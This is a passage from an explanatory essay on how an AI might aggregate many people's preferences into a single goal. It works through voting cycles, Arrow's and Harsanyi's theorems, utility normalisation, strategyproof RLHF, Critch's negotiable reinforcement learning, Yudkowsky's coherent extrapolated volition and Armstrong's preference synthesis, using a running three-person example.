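| Australian elections | 328 | 0 |
| Small online polls | 22,309 | about 26% |

Even the one national case, Peru's presidential election of 2011, is doubtful, because the cycle vanished when Barbaro and Kurella weighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups of voters. They found cycles in five of the 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates they examined, or 0.06%. By comparison, if three people ranked three options at random without ties, they would produce a cycle about 5.6% of the time (12 of the 216 possible combinations).

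They explain this by saying that voters largely judge parties by how close the parties are to them on a left-right scale. Few electorates are strictly single-peaked, but people seldom rank the middle party last, which is enough to prevent a cycle. In the 2017 Dutch election, for example, three parties were almost level, but a cycle would have needed many more voters with one particular ordering, which only about 5% of respondents had.

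Cycles sometimes occur in elections for public office. In head-to-head comparisons for a 2022 school board seat in Oakland, California, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. Hutchinson took the seat. Todd and Volić compared four methods of choosing a winner in the 16 American and Scottish elections that lacked a Condorcet winner, and their own method agreed with the other three in only six. So when there is no Condorcet winner, the result depends a lot on which method the designers chose.

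Elections are probably a poor guide to a vote on ideal worlds. The online polls may be a better one because their subjects vary so much. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) reports that 86% of the elections in a varied collection had a strict Condorcet winner, but only 37% of those that ranked cities did, and cities, like worlds, differ in many ways at once. Many of the online polls had only a few dozen voters, though, and some may have lacked a winner because of ties rather than cycles.

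An AI could also offer far more options than any ballot paper, including every way of dividing the galaxies among Ada, Ben and Chen. If each of them just wants as many galaxies as possible, no division can beat all the others. In any division, at least one person has some galaxies, and the other two would vote to take them and split them.

### Giving up another condition

The crude rule that treats two worlds as equal whenever people disagree about them never produces a cycle of strict preferences, but it leaves Ada, Ben and Chen with a three-way tie. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that relaxing the ordering condition so that only the group's strict preferences need to be transitive always leads to an oligarchy, a set of people who get their way when they all agree and who can each veto any change. If the oligarchy includes everyone, a single objector can keep the AI from ranking any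 alternative above the present state of things, however bad that state is for others.

Dropping independence is more attractive, because the condition excludes information that seems relevant. The political scientist Gerry Mackie gives the example of the 2000 American presidential election, where independence would require the group's ranking of Al Gore and George W. Bush not to depend on what voters thought of Ralph Nader, who was also running.

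A lemma in *Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* gives a further reason for doubt. If half of humanity ranks Bliss first and the other half ranks it last, the conditions force the group to put Bliss at the very top or the very bottom. Suppose the group ranking were instead Garden, Bliss, Stars. Everyone could move Stars above Garden without changing how they rank Bliss against either. By independence, the group would still have to rank Bliss between the two, with Garden on top. But the conditions forbid ranking Garden above Stars when everyone prefers Stars.

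Without independence, the choice between two worlds can depend on people's opinions of a third that nobody will build. People can exploit this by misreporting what they think of the third.

The remaining option is to ask people for more than orderings. They could grade each world, and the AI could rank the worlds by median grade. Suppose Ada, Ben and Chen grade Garden "excellent", "terrible" and "good", Stars "fair", "excellent" and "terrible", and Bliss "terrible", "poor" and "excellent". The medians are "good" for Garden, "fair" for Stars and "poor" for Bliss, so Garden wins. No cycle can arise, because each world's median depends only on its own grades. With an odd number of people, this method satisfies versions of all five of Arrow's conditions, rewritten for grades. Arrow acknowledged late in life that his framework had left this possibility out.

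The method works only if people mean the same thing by "good". If they do not, an impossibility much like Arrow's returns. Sen proved that numerical utilities do not avoid Arrow's impossibility either, unless they can be compared between people. If they can, many rules are available, including adding everyone's utilities together.

### Lying to the arbiter

So far everyone has reported their preferences honestly. Suppose the AI uses the knockout schedule in which Garden meets Stars and the winner meets Bliss. If everyone is honest, Bliss wins, which is Ada's worst outcome. But if Ada claims to prefer Stars to Garden, Stars wins the first round and then beats Bliss, so she gets her second choice. Ben gets his favourite world, and Chen gets his worst.

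Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that nearly every rule sometimes lets a person gain by reporting a false ordering. Their theorem covers rules that pick one world from people's orderings without using chance, where at least three worlds could each win. If nobody can ever gain by lying under such a rule, the rule is a dictatorship. The post *strategyproof mechanisms impossibilities*, on the online forum LessWrong, works through the case of two people choosing among three colours. Once the rule favours one of them in a single dispute, it has to favour the same person in every other dispute, or somebody will have a reason to lie. Asking people how strongly they prefer each world makes matters worse, since they can then exaggerate as well.

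The problem already applies to language models that learn from people's ratings. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) analyses training in which several raters with different preferences each want to influence the finished model. It proves that a single dishonest rater can make the result of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad. In the paper's example, a rater who disagrees with everyone else pretends to care enormously about a feature that matters to nobody.

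Methods that make honesty every rater's best policy can also produce poor outcomes. Kleine Buening and colleagues used the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to show that with k raters, any such method can in the worst case achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible average utility, or 1% with a hundred raters. They propose a compromise that estimates each rater's preferences separately and takes the median for each feature. A rater whose wish is already above the median gains nothing by exaggerating it, because the median doesn't move. Some incentive to lie remains, but it shrinks as the data grow. The guarantee assumes that the AI can adjust every feature independently, which would not hold for a perfect universe if Berlin was right that the great goods conflict.

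The theorem does not apply to rules that use chance. If the AI picks one person at random and follows that person's ordering, nobody has a reason to lie about their preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses this rule as its main example of a method with this property.

An AI that could read preferences directly would escape it too, because Ada could no longer pretend to prefer Stars. The AI could then safely use rules that are easy to manipulate, including ones that break independence. People might still try to change what others want, for instance by raising their children to love Stars, and the AI would read those preferences as genuine.

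Reading minds would not remove Arrow's problem, since Ada, Ben and Chen's honest orderings produced the cycle. One could argue that a mind-reading AI needs a rule only for the preferences people actually have, and the economist Paul Samuelson made a similar argument against Arrow. Later theorists replied with versions of the theorem that apply to a single combination of orderings. These require the rule to treat any two pairs of worlds alike if the same people are on each side. Samuelson ridiculed that requirement because it would make taking from the rich equivalent to taking from the poor. His objection is a good one, but it helps the AI only if somebody tells it which differences between worlds matter besides people's orderings. The AI will also need a rule for more than one combination if it is to go on serving people whose preferences change.

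## Adding up everyone's utilities

The simplest rule that uses the strength of people's preferences is to add up their utilities and build the world with the largest total. Garden gets 10 + 0 + 8 = 18, Stars gets 6 + 10 + 0 = 16 and Bliss gets 0 + 3 + 10 = 13, so the AI builds Garden, even though it is Ben's worst world. Ranking worlds by their totals can't produce a cycle, and a tie is unlikely because two totals would have to match exactly.

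Adding up everyone's utilities is an old utilitarian idea, but *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) points out that John Stuart Mill and later utilitarians took it for granted. The economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for it in 1955.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's first premise is that each person's preferences obey the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty. The first two axioms are completeness and transitivity. The third, independence, means that if Ada prefers Garden to Stars, she also prefers a coin toss between Garden and Bliss to a coin toss between Stars and Bliss. The fourth, continuity, rules out infinitely strong preferences, so Ada must accept some tiny risk of Bliss for a chance of getting Garden instead of Stars. A person whose preferences obey all four axioms ranks lotteries by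 their probability-weighted average utility, which is why one gamble was enough to set Ada's utility for Stars at 6.

The second premise is that the arbiter's own ranking obeys the same axioms. The third is the Pareto condition applied to lotteries: if everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the arbiter, and if someone also finds it better, the arbiter must rank it higher. Harsanyi's theorem is that the arbiter's utility for a world then has to be a weighted sum,

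a × Ada's utility + b × Ben's utility + c × Chen's utility,

where a, b and c are positive numbers.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a proof that needs very little mathematics. In one version, the arbiter can give Ada a garden, Ben a starship, both or neither, and each of them cares only about their own present. Giving neither counts as 0 for everyone. Compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads means both get their presents and tails means neither does. In the second, heads means only Ada gets hers and tails means only Ben gets his. Either toss gives Ada a 50% chance of a garden and Ben a 50% chance of a starship, so neither of them minds which one the arbiter uses. By the Pareto condition, the arbiter must be indifferent too. Half its utility for giving both presents therefore equals half its utility for giving only Ada's plus half its utility for giving only Ben's, so its utility for giving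 both is the sum of its utilities for giving each alone.

The second step uses Ada's own utilities. Suppose a full garden is worth 10 to her and a small one 6. She finds the small garden as good as a 60% chance of the full one, and Ben gets nothing in either case, so the arbiter must value the small garden at 60% of the full one. The arbiter's utility for each of Ada's presents is therefore her utility multiplied by a constant, which is her weight.

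This proof assumes that the arbiter can combine anything Ada might get with anything Ben might get. Harsanyi made the same assumption without stating it. Later proofs drop it, but then several sets of weights may fit the same ranking.

Egalitarians can object to the first step. The first coin toss always leaves Ada and Ben equal, while the second always leaves one of them with nothing, so someone who values equality in itself has a reason to prefer the first toss even though neither Ada nor Ben does. The economist Peter Diamond objected to the second premise in 1967. If there is only one present, tossing a coin for it seems fairer than handing it to Ada. But an arbiter that values both outcomes equally and obeys independence must value the toss only as much as giving the present to either person outright.

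The theorem's premises needn't hold exactly. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that an arbiter that violates the Pareto condition only slightly still has a utility close to a weighted sum. A more serious limit is that the theorem assumes the same people exist in every world, so it doesn't cover the extra people in Stars.

### Whether the total measures welfare

Someone who accepts all three premises can still doubt that the total measures how well off people are. Ada's utility of 6 for Stars is based on which gambles she would take. Suppose her real benefit from each world is the square of her utility: 100 from Garden, 36 from Stars and 0 from Bliss. Stars then gives her just over a third of the benefit of Garden, and she values it as highly as a 60% chance of Garden and a 40% chance of Bliss only because she dislikes risk.

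If everyone is like this, the arbiter adds up square roots of welfare. To a utilitarian, a world where two people have 5 units of welfare each is as good as one where one person has 10 and the other has none. The square roots sum to about 4.5 in the equal world and 3.2 in the unequal one, so the arbiter prefers the equal world. Philosophers call this view prioritarianism because it gives priority to the worse off.

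Amartya Sen raised this objection in the 1970s, and John Weymark later formalized it. Harsanyi replied that Sen was proposing to act like a utilitarian while avoiding the name, which he called a "camouflage operation". In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves concedes that Harsanyi missed Sen's point but thinks he was right to be puzzled by it. If one box is "twice the size" of another, that could refer to edge length, face area or volume, and nobody is wrong until someone picks a measure. Greaves argues that "well-being" was similarly indefinite before decision theory, so using lotteries to measure it was a legitimate choice.

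There are other ways to measure welfare. One could ask how many years of a mediocre life are worth one good year, but this assumes that the value of a life adds up year by year. One could count the smallest steps of pleasure a person can notice, but then a more sensitive person gains more welfare from the same rise in income. Greaves is probably right that no measure is obviously the true one. But that also supports Sen's view, because a different reasonable measure could lead to a different best world. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) admits that he and Sen overlooked a feature of expected utility theory that Harsanyi's defenders rely on, but he doesn't think it rescues Harsanyi's conclusion.

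The objection is less damaging for an AI meant to satisfy preferences, since its designers never promised to measure welfare. But they have to answer it if they mean the numbers to represent what is good for people. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk conclude from the dispute that, under Harsanyi's premises, how cautious one should be with a single person's welfare determines how much priority the worse off should get.

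### Weights that no choice reveals

The theorem also does not determine the weights. Doubling Ben's scale gives Garden 18, Stars 26 and Bliss 16, so Stars wins. Halving Ada's scale instead gives every world 13. Multiplying hers by 0.4 gives Garden 12, Stars 12.4 and Bliss 13, so Bliss wins. Each of the three worlds is best under some set of positive weights, and every such set satisfies Harsanyi's premises.

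We can't tell from people's choices which scale is right, however much data we have. If we double Ben's scale, he gives Stars 20, Bliss 6 and Garden 0. He still finds Bliss exactly as good as a 30% chance of Stars and a 70% chance of Garden, because 0.3 × 20 = 6, and all his other choices stay the same too. Offers of money don't help much either. If Ben would pay twice as much as Ada for his favourite world, he may just be richer. We could ask Ada whether she would rather be herself in Garden or Ben in Stars, but her answer would reflect her opinion of Ben's life, and Ben may disagree with it.

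Harsanyi replied that a rational arbiter has to act as if it had compared people's utilities, just as a rational gambler acts as if each outcome had a probability. He is right, since an AI that follows his premises and builds Garden has in effect chosen weights that rank Garden first. But his reply doesn't help the AI choose those weights.

He also imagined an impartial observer who picks a world while having an equal chance of being any of the people in it. The equal chances make the weights equal, but only after the observer has put being Ada in Garden and being Ben in Stars on one scale. The version in *Measure of Morality* (2025) has the same difficulty. It adds the condition that swapping people's utility levels makes no difference, but this makes the weights equal only relative to scales that someone has already fixed.

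People compare one another's feelings all the time. A parent, for example, often knows which of two children wants something more. These judgments rely on people being broadly alike. An AI could extend them by measuring brain activity, but equal activity might not mean equal welfare in two different brains. The AI would have to assume that it does before using the measurements to decide how much weight to give each person's utility.

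### Equal range and equal variance

Designers who can't compare people's feelings might settle for a fair convention. The most common one gives everyone the same range, so each person's best world counts as 10 and their worst as 0. The utilities of Ada, Ben and Chen already run from 0 to 10, so Garden wins under this rule.

Equal range is flawed, however, because adding a world nobody wants can change which world wins. Suppose the list also includes Agony, a world of universal suffering. Ada puts it at −90 on her old scale, while Ben and Chen mind it no more than the worlds they already ranked last. Ada's range has grown from 10 to 100, so after rescaling she gives Garden 10, Stars 9.6, Bliss 9 and Agony 0. The totals are now 18 for Garden, 19.6 for Stars, 22 for Bliss and 0 for Agony. Adding Agony makes Bliss win, and Ada loses influence over the choice among the other three worlds because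 she cares so much about avoiding Agony.

No rescaling method fully avoids this kind of problem. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post, states that if a method respects unanimity and has no dictator, irrelevant options can affect its result and people can gain by lying. Arrow's theorem places similar limits on voting rules.

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues for equal variance instead. Variance is the average squared distance of a person's utilities from their mean, and the method divides each person's utilities by its square root, the standard deviation. The paper applies this mainly to someone unsure which moral theory is true, to give each theory equal influence. Equal range fails there because it depends only on the extremes. For example, a woman might be 99% sure of a form of utilitarianism that recognises vast goods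 and evils, and 1% sure of a theory that sorts all acts into permitted and forbidden. With equal ranges, telling a lie is as bad on the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the first, so she mustn't lie to a murderer at her door to save her family. Equal variance reduces the second theory's influence, because a theory that puts many acts at each extreme has a large variance for its range.

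In the three-person example, it changes almost nothing because the standard deviations are so close (4.1 for Ada, 4.2 for Ben and 4.3 for Chen), and Garden still wins.

The result of the calculation depends on which options it covers. Redoing it for each new list of options can lead to cyclical choices, so the paper recommends doing it once, over every option the chooser might ever face. That set is enormous for an AI that can build universes.

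### The man who wanted one thing

*A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, another forum post, describes a thought experiment whose result depends on the size of this set. Bob values only one option and considers all the others equally worthless. An AI gives everyone's utilities the same variance and maximises the total.

Suppose there are N options, and Bob gives his favourite a utility of 1 and the rest 0. His mean is 1/N and his variance is (1/N)(1 − 1/N). Dividing his utilities by the square root of the variance makes the gap between his favourite and every other option N/√(N − 1), or about √N. With 101 options, the gap is 10.1.

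Ordinary people's preferences have no such peak. Someone who loves a world full of pleasant lives will love a slightly altered version nearly as much, so they have many near-best options and, for similar reasons, many near-worst ones. If half the options are good for someone and half are bad, the gap between the good and bad options after rescaling is 2, however many options there are. To outvote eight billion such people who all think his favourite is terrible, Bob needs √N to exceed 16 billion, which takes about 2.6 × 10²⁰ options. Just 68 yes-or-no decisions about how to arrange the world produce more options than that, enough for Bob to get his favourite, whatever it is.

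Even if nobody is quite like Bob, the formula also gives extra weight to milder cases. A zealot who would be content with one world in a million, and finds the rest equally worthless, has a gap of about 1,000 and counts as much as 500 ordinary people. Unless the AI can read minds, anyone who understands the formula could also gain influence by pretending to be Bob.

One reply is to limit the options. On a shortlist of 101 worlds, Bob counts only as much as about five people. But whoever writes the shortlist has much of the power, and adding near-copies of some worlds changes everyone's weight. Another reply is to cap how much any one person can count. Equal range does this by allowing Bob 10 points like everybody else, but it brings back the problem with Agony. A cap also treats Bob the same as someone who would be tortured in one of the worlds and has good reason to care enormously.

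*Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* describes a third method, which fixes the distance between a person's best option and their average one. This reduces Bob's weight to about half that of an ordinary person, but it gives too much weight to someone with the opposite preferences, who likes every world equally except one. His average is only 1/N below his best, so rescaling multiplies his dislike by N. He can then block that world even if billions of others want it.

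### When people disagree about facts

So far everyone has agreed on the odds in every lottery. But Ada might expect starships to fail while Ben expects them to succeed. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) uses a small example to show how much trouble this disagreement causes.

Two people own a robot that is about to find a cake, which it can split or give whole to either of them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. They disagree only about what the robot's camera will show. The first owner is 90% sure the cake will look red, and the second is 90% sure it will look green. Suppose they agree that the first owner gets the whole cake if it looks red and the second gets it if it looks green. Each then expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet to splitting the cake.

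Suppose the robot averages the owners' beliefs and adds their utilities. It then considers red and green equally likely, so it expects the bet to give each owner 15, for a total of 30. Splitting the cake gives a total of 40, so the robot prefers to split it, even though both owners prefer the bet.

Procedures other than averaging run into the same problem. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making* (1979), Hylland and Zeckhauser considered every procedure that derives a group's beliefs only from its members' beliefs and its values only from their values. They proved that if the group must adopt any belief that all its members share, and must never choose an option when another is better for everyone, then it must take its beliefs entirely from one person. In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1993), Philippe Mongin reached a similar result without assuming that the group handles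 beliefs and values separately. When people's beliefs differ enough, an arbiter that obeys the axioms can meet the full Pareto condition only if everyone has the same tastes, and when their tastes differ enough, only if everyone has the same beliefs.

Mongin (2016, written in 1997) blamed what he called spurious unanimity. The cake's owners want the same bet only because they disagree about the camera, like the two duellists who each overestimate their chances. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler responded by weakening the Pareto condition so that the arbiter no longer has to follow this kind of agreement. The arbiter can then average people's beliefs and add up their utilities.

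Critch kept the full Pareto condition and found that an AI that meets it must maximise a weighted sum of each person's expected utility, calculated from that person's own beliefs. Each expected utility is a sum over the things the AI might observe, with each term multiplied by the probability the person gives that observation. So after an observation, the AI has to multiply each person's weight by the probability that person had given it. If the two owners start with equal weights and the cake looks red, the first owner's weight becomes 0.9 and the second's becomes 0.1. Giving the first owner the whole cake then scores 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving it all to the second scores 3.

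The effect compounds, so if the same owner gets ten such predictions right in a row, the weights become 9¹⁰ to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1. Someone who is badly wrong about the world therefore loses nearly all say over the universe the AI builds, although mistaken beliefs don't make their wishes any less important. When everyone has the same beliefs, the weights never change, and the result is Harsanyi's weighted sum.

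Critch makes the strong assumption that the two sides know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If only one side has seen some piece of evidence, the other should change its mind rather than bet. People could also misreport their beliefs. And the Pareto condition alone permits an AI that serves one side and ignores the other.

Whether the shift in weights is a flaw depends on where the AI's target comes from. Critch has in mind two nations that might otherwise build rival systems, and they would want every bet that both expect to win. Designers trying to be fair to everyone have less reason to let people gamble away their influence, so the weaker Pareto condition seems better for them.

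### Products and the worst off

Maximizing the sum of utilities can mean ruining a few people for the sake of small gains to many. If a billion people gain 0.01 each, the total rises by 10 million, which outweighs nearly a million people falling from 10 to 0. John Rawls thought that people who didn't know their place in society would instead choose the arrangement that was best for the worst-off. The mathematician John Nash proposed another alternative for bargaining, which is to maximize the product of people's gains over what they would get without an agreement.

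If each person's worst world counts as 0, both alternatives produce a three-way tie in the example. Every world leaves somebody at 0, so the lowest utility and the product are both always 0. However, the rules give different results if the arbiter may draw lots.

| Rule | What the arbiter does | Ada | Ben | Chen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | Garden for certain | 10 | 0 | 8 | 18 |
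| Best for the worst off | 26% Garden, 43% Stars, 31% Bliss | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 15.6 |
| Largest product | 56% Garden, 44% Stars | 8.2 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 17.1 |

The figures for the three people are expected utilities. No lottery can give all three more than 5.2, because half of Ada's utility plus all of Ben's and Chen's would then exceed 13, and that sum is exactly 13 in every world and so in every lottery.

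Both alternatives break Harsanyi's second premise, because the arbiter prefers a lottery to every world it might produce. Harsanyi's followers see this as irrational, since somebody still gets their worst world once the draw is over. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post on what goal to give an AI, argues against adding any term for equality. It says that our sense of fairness developed for sharing out goods, and that utilities already reflect that a second meal is worth less than a first. The post recommends giving up that sense where it conflicts with the axioms. But the axioms also rest on intuition, and in Diamond's coin toss many people find fairness more convincing than independence.

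A big advantage of the product rule is that nobody has to compare Ben's feelings with Ada's, because doubling Ben's scale doubles every product and leaves the choice the same. But the choice depends heavily on what would happen without an agreement. Suppose that outcome lies 2 points below the worst world for each person. The products are then 12 × 2 × 10 = 240 for Garden, 192 for Stars and 120 for Bliss, so Garden is the best single world. If the outcome instead lies 10 points below Ada's worst world and stays 2 points below the others', Garden gets 400, Stars 384 and Bliss 600. The rule then chooses Bliss, the world Ada likes least, because she has the most to lose if there is no agreement.

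## Coherent extrapolated volition

Every rule so far works with the wishes people already have, including wishes that rest on mistakes. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that an AI should first work out what people would want if they were wiser and better informed, and then act on whatever they would agree about. He wrote it for a research institute that studied how to make very powerful AI safe. The proposal, usually shortened to CEV, is one of the best-known answers to what such an AI should aim for.

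### What Fred asks for and what he wants

Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls Fred's request for box A his decision, and says that his volition is for box B because he would have asked for that box if he had known where the diamond was. Someone who knows this and gives him box A follows his instructions but doesn't help him.

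This case is easy because Fred lacks only one fact. Suppose instead that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and the question is what a powerful AI should do. He would need years of education to answer, and he might end up with views that today's Fred would not recognise. A slightly different education might lead him to different ones. Some of his present wishes still bear on the question. For example, he would not want a machine to cover the solar system with paperclips, though he may not know what a paperclip is.

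The AI needs a definite procedure for working out Fred's volition from his brain. Yudkowsky calls such a procedure a dynamic, and he describes the one he proposes in a single sentence, in terms he admits are poetic.

| Clause | What the AI should do |
|---|---|
| "knew more" | Correct false beliefs, such as Fred's belief about the boxes |
| "thought faster" | Work out what people would prefer after more thought, or with better minds |
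| "were more the people we wished we were" | Discount motives that people would rather not have |
| "had grown up farther together" | Include the influence people would have on one another |
| "converges rather than diverges" | Leave options open where it cannot predict what people would decide |
| "cohere rather than interfere" | Act where people's wishes support each other |
| "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" | Ignore desires that people would not want it to count |
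| "interpreted as we wish that interpreted" | Revise or replace the procedure if people would want that |

The clause about the people we wish we were covers more than factual errors. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect others, when in fact he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his hatred. If the AI finds that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, it does not count the killing as part of his volition. The AI then favors Fred's moral belief over his hatred, as Fred himself hopes to do.

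Yudkowsky adds three measures of how much the AI can trust a result. Spread is unpredictability, as when there is a 30% chance that Fred will want a banana tomorrow and no further calculation can settle whether he will. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred would refuse the banana if he got it and complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred today. The distance is short for box B, because he would agree at once. At medium distance, he would need a lot of education and argument before the result seemed obvious, and at long distance he would find it incomprehensible. Yudkowsky calls these measures ad hoc and gives no formulas for them.

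### Strength, numbers and vetoes

The AI acts only where it finds coherence, meaning strong and clear agreement among many people's volitions without strong opposition. The strength and clarity of a preference count as well as the number of people who hold it. Yudkowsky says that a strong, unmuddled preference of 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference of 60%. If the AI added up the strengths of preferences, each person in the minority would have to care more than six times as much as each person in the majority to outweigh them. If it also halved the weight of muddled preferences, the threshold would fall to three times.

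These figures assume that the AI can measure everyone's strength of feeling on one scale. Yudkowsky doesn't explain how. Making Ben wiser wouldn't make the strength of his feelings easier to compare with Ada's, so designers would still need a convention, such as scaling each person's preferences to have equal variance.

The AI needs less agreement to stop something than to cause it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's very distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. The further the AI extrapolates, the more it should use the result to decide what to prevent rather than what to bring about.

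If spread and muddle are too great, the AI leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, suspends itself or shuts down. A later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, adds that disagreement in one area need not stop the AI from acting in others. If nearly everyone would want to avoid being turned into paperclips but people would still differ about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips and take no action on toppings.

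Suppose that Ada, Ben and Chen reflect for years and still give the three worlds the same numbers as before. Each world has someone who ranks it last and is not at all muddled about it, so the AI has no mandate to build any of them. It would leave the present world roughly as it is, even though all three people might want to replace it, because they don't agree on a replacement.

Two days after writing these rules, Yudkowsky changed his mind about their role. If changing the rules requires broad agreement, the programmers' first choices become very hard to undo. He therefore wanted the extrapolation to be a starting point for finding out what humanity would want an AI to do. The answer might be another kind of AI, a constitution, or no such system at all. He guessed that people would want something like emergency first aid for civilisation, with the rest left to them.

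### Agreeing on a method before knowing the answer

Much of CEV's appeal is that people who disagree about values can still accept it. Arbital compares them to two scientists, one of whom thinks an electron has a mass of 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams and the other a million times less. Neither would accept the other's figure or be happy with one in between, but both could agree to let an AI find the answer by experiment. The procedure also protects people from their own moral errors. Arbital suggests that if the ancient Greeks had written their values into a superintelligence, they would have chosen glorious death in battle.

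People can agree to use CEV most easily before anyone knows the result, and some have reason to fear that result. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that only 20% of humanity cares about being kind, even after extrapolation. The other 80% might approve a rule that lets anyone with a computer create innocent minds and torture them, because the rule would not harm the people voting for it. He admits that his version of CEV does not rule this out, but he refuses to write a bill of rights into the starting procedure because he thinks that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

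Yudkowsky considers adding a Last Judge, a person who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no. But the judge may also veto improvements. Yudkowsky points out that most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of 2000. Arbital describes a longer procedure. The AI extrapolates everyone, then separately extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, whose combined volition can accept or reject the result. If they reject it, the AI tries again without the parts of people's extrapolated thinking that would ignore everyone else's welfare if they had the power to. If the contributors reject that too, the AI shuts down, so the procedure protects the kind minority only if the contributors belong to it.

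Yudkowsky never presented CEV as finished. In 2004 he wrote that he might scrap it the following year. Arbital describes it as the ideal target for an advanced AI if its makers are extremely confident that they can aim the AI at something very complicated. It also describes CEV as far too difficult for a first attempt, and recommends beginning with an AI that performs limited tasks. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky wrote that CEV was probably not a good thing for humans of ordinary intelligence to try to implement, even with a long time to deliberate.

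### When one person's wishes conflict

One person's preferences may conflict even before the AI compares them with anyone else's. An example on Arbital is someone who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. This is like the majority cycle, but within one person's preferences. Experimenters can produce such cycles by making a different quality stand out in each comparison. The AI could offer all three toppings at once and see which one the person takes, measure which they enjoy most, or explain the cycle and ask what they would like done about it. These methods may select different toppings.

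The researcher Stuart Armstrong worked out a detailed plan for turning one person's preferences into a single utility function. He describes it in a 2019 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong*. He starts from a mathematical result he helped to prove, that nobody can work out both a person's preferences and how rational the person is from behaviour alone. Someone who eats a whole cake may love cake, or may want to stop but lack the self-control. More observations of the same kind won't settle which is true without an assumption about the person's preferences or rationality.

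Armstrong assumes that preferences lie in the small mental models people use when they compare situations. Someone planning to see a film may imagine going with a friend and going alone, and judge the first to be better. The comparison leaves out almost everything else in the universe, so Armstrong calls it a partial preference. He plans to collect many of these, partly by asking short hypothetical questions that are unlikely to change the person's mind. The AI then extends each one to other situations, weights it by its strength, and adds up the results. People also have preferences about their preferences, such as a wish to be less selfish, and these raise or lower the weights of the others.

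Suppose Chen cares about pleasure with a weight of 6 and understanding with a weight of 4. Bliss offers full pleasure and no understanding, so it scores 6 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 6. Garden offers 0.4 of the possible pleasure and 0.8 of the possible understanding, so it scores 6 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.8 = 5.6. But Chen also wishes he cared less about pleasure. If the AI therefore lowers the weight of pleasure to 4, Bliss scores 4 and Garden scores 4.8. Chen then prefers Garden to Bliss, so Garden beats both other worlds by 2 votes to 1 and the majority cycle disappears. The universe everybody gets can therefore depend on how much the AI defers to one person's wish to have different preferences.

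Armstrong doesn't think there is a uniquely correct way to set such weights. His plan has default rules so that the process always reaches a result, but a person's own views about the process can override many of them. For instance, the defaults simply add up wishes about the world, but combine wishes about what sort of person to be so that none of them loses too much. He aims for an adequate synthesis, and suggests that if a small change in the procedure would lead to disaster, something is wrong with the whole approach. This test is sensible, but it doesn't choose between Garden and Bliss, since neither is a disaster for Chen. In *Full toy model for preference learning*, which applies the plan to a simple artificial agent, Armstrong suspects that there may be a cleaner way to combine partial preferences than his own.

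He also distrusts the idea of letting a person reflect until their values are consistent, because consistent values can still be very far from where the person began. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he says he wants a result that is both consistent and close to its starting point. The person's initial preferences can't always take priority, because some rest on false beliefs.

Tan and colleagues want alignment research to move beyond the assumption that a utility function can represent what drives human behaviour. The philosopher Magnus Vinding makes a more radical objection in *Is AI Alignment Possible?*, arguing that even one person's preferences do not determine what that person would want in the future. A brain can't hold enough information to describe the present world precisely, let alone every future one, so it can't contain precise preferences about them. People instead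 have rough preferences that change with experience. Vinding reports switching from classical utilitarianism to negative utilitarianism, which gives priority to reducing suffering, after encountering a modest number of new arguments. He compares idealising someone's preferences to calling human DNA an idealised form of our ancestors' DNA, even though the earlier DNA did not already contain the later form.

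The point about information proves less than Vinding thinks, because a short rule can rank an unlimited number of worlds. "The more happy people, the better" fits in any brain and ranks universes that nobody has imagined. But few people hold such a rule without exceptions, and even this one leaves open which computers, if any, could be happy. His point about sensitivity is more serious. If hearing a few arguments in a different order would have led Vinding to different ethics, the AI has to choose an order or accept that there are several extrapolated Vindings. Yudkowsky calls this spread, and an AI that followed his rules would hold back. CEV could survive the objection but might then specify very little about what a perfect universe contains.

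### Reflecting alone or together

Designers could extrapolate Ada, Ben and Chen separately and then combine the results, or extrapolate them as a group that talks and argues. Yudkowsky prefers the group because he thinks company helps make people kind, and he does not want to know what people would become if they made their decisions alone in a padded cell. Arbital's short definition includes knowledge, arguments and self-knowledge, but not growing up together.

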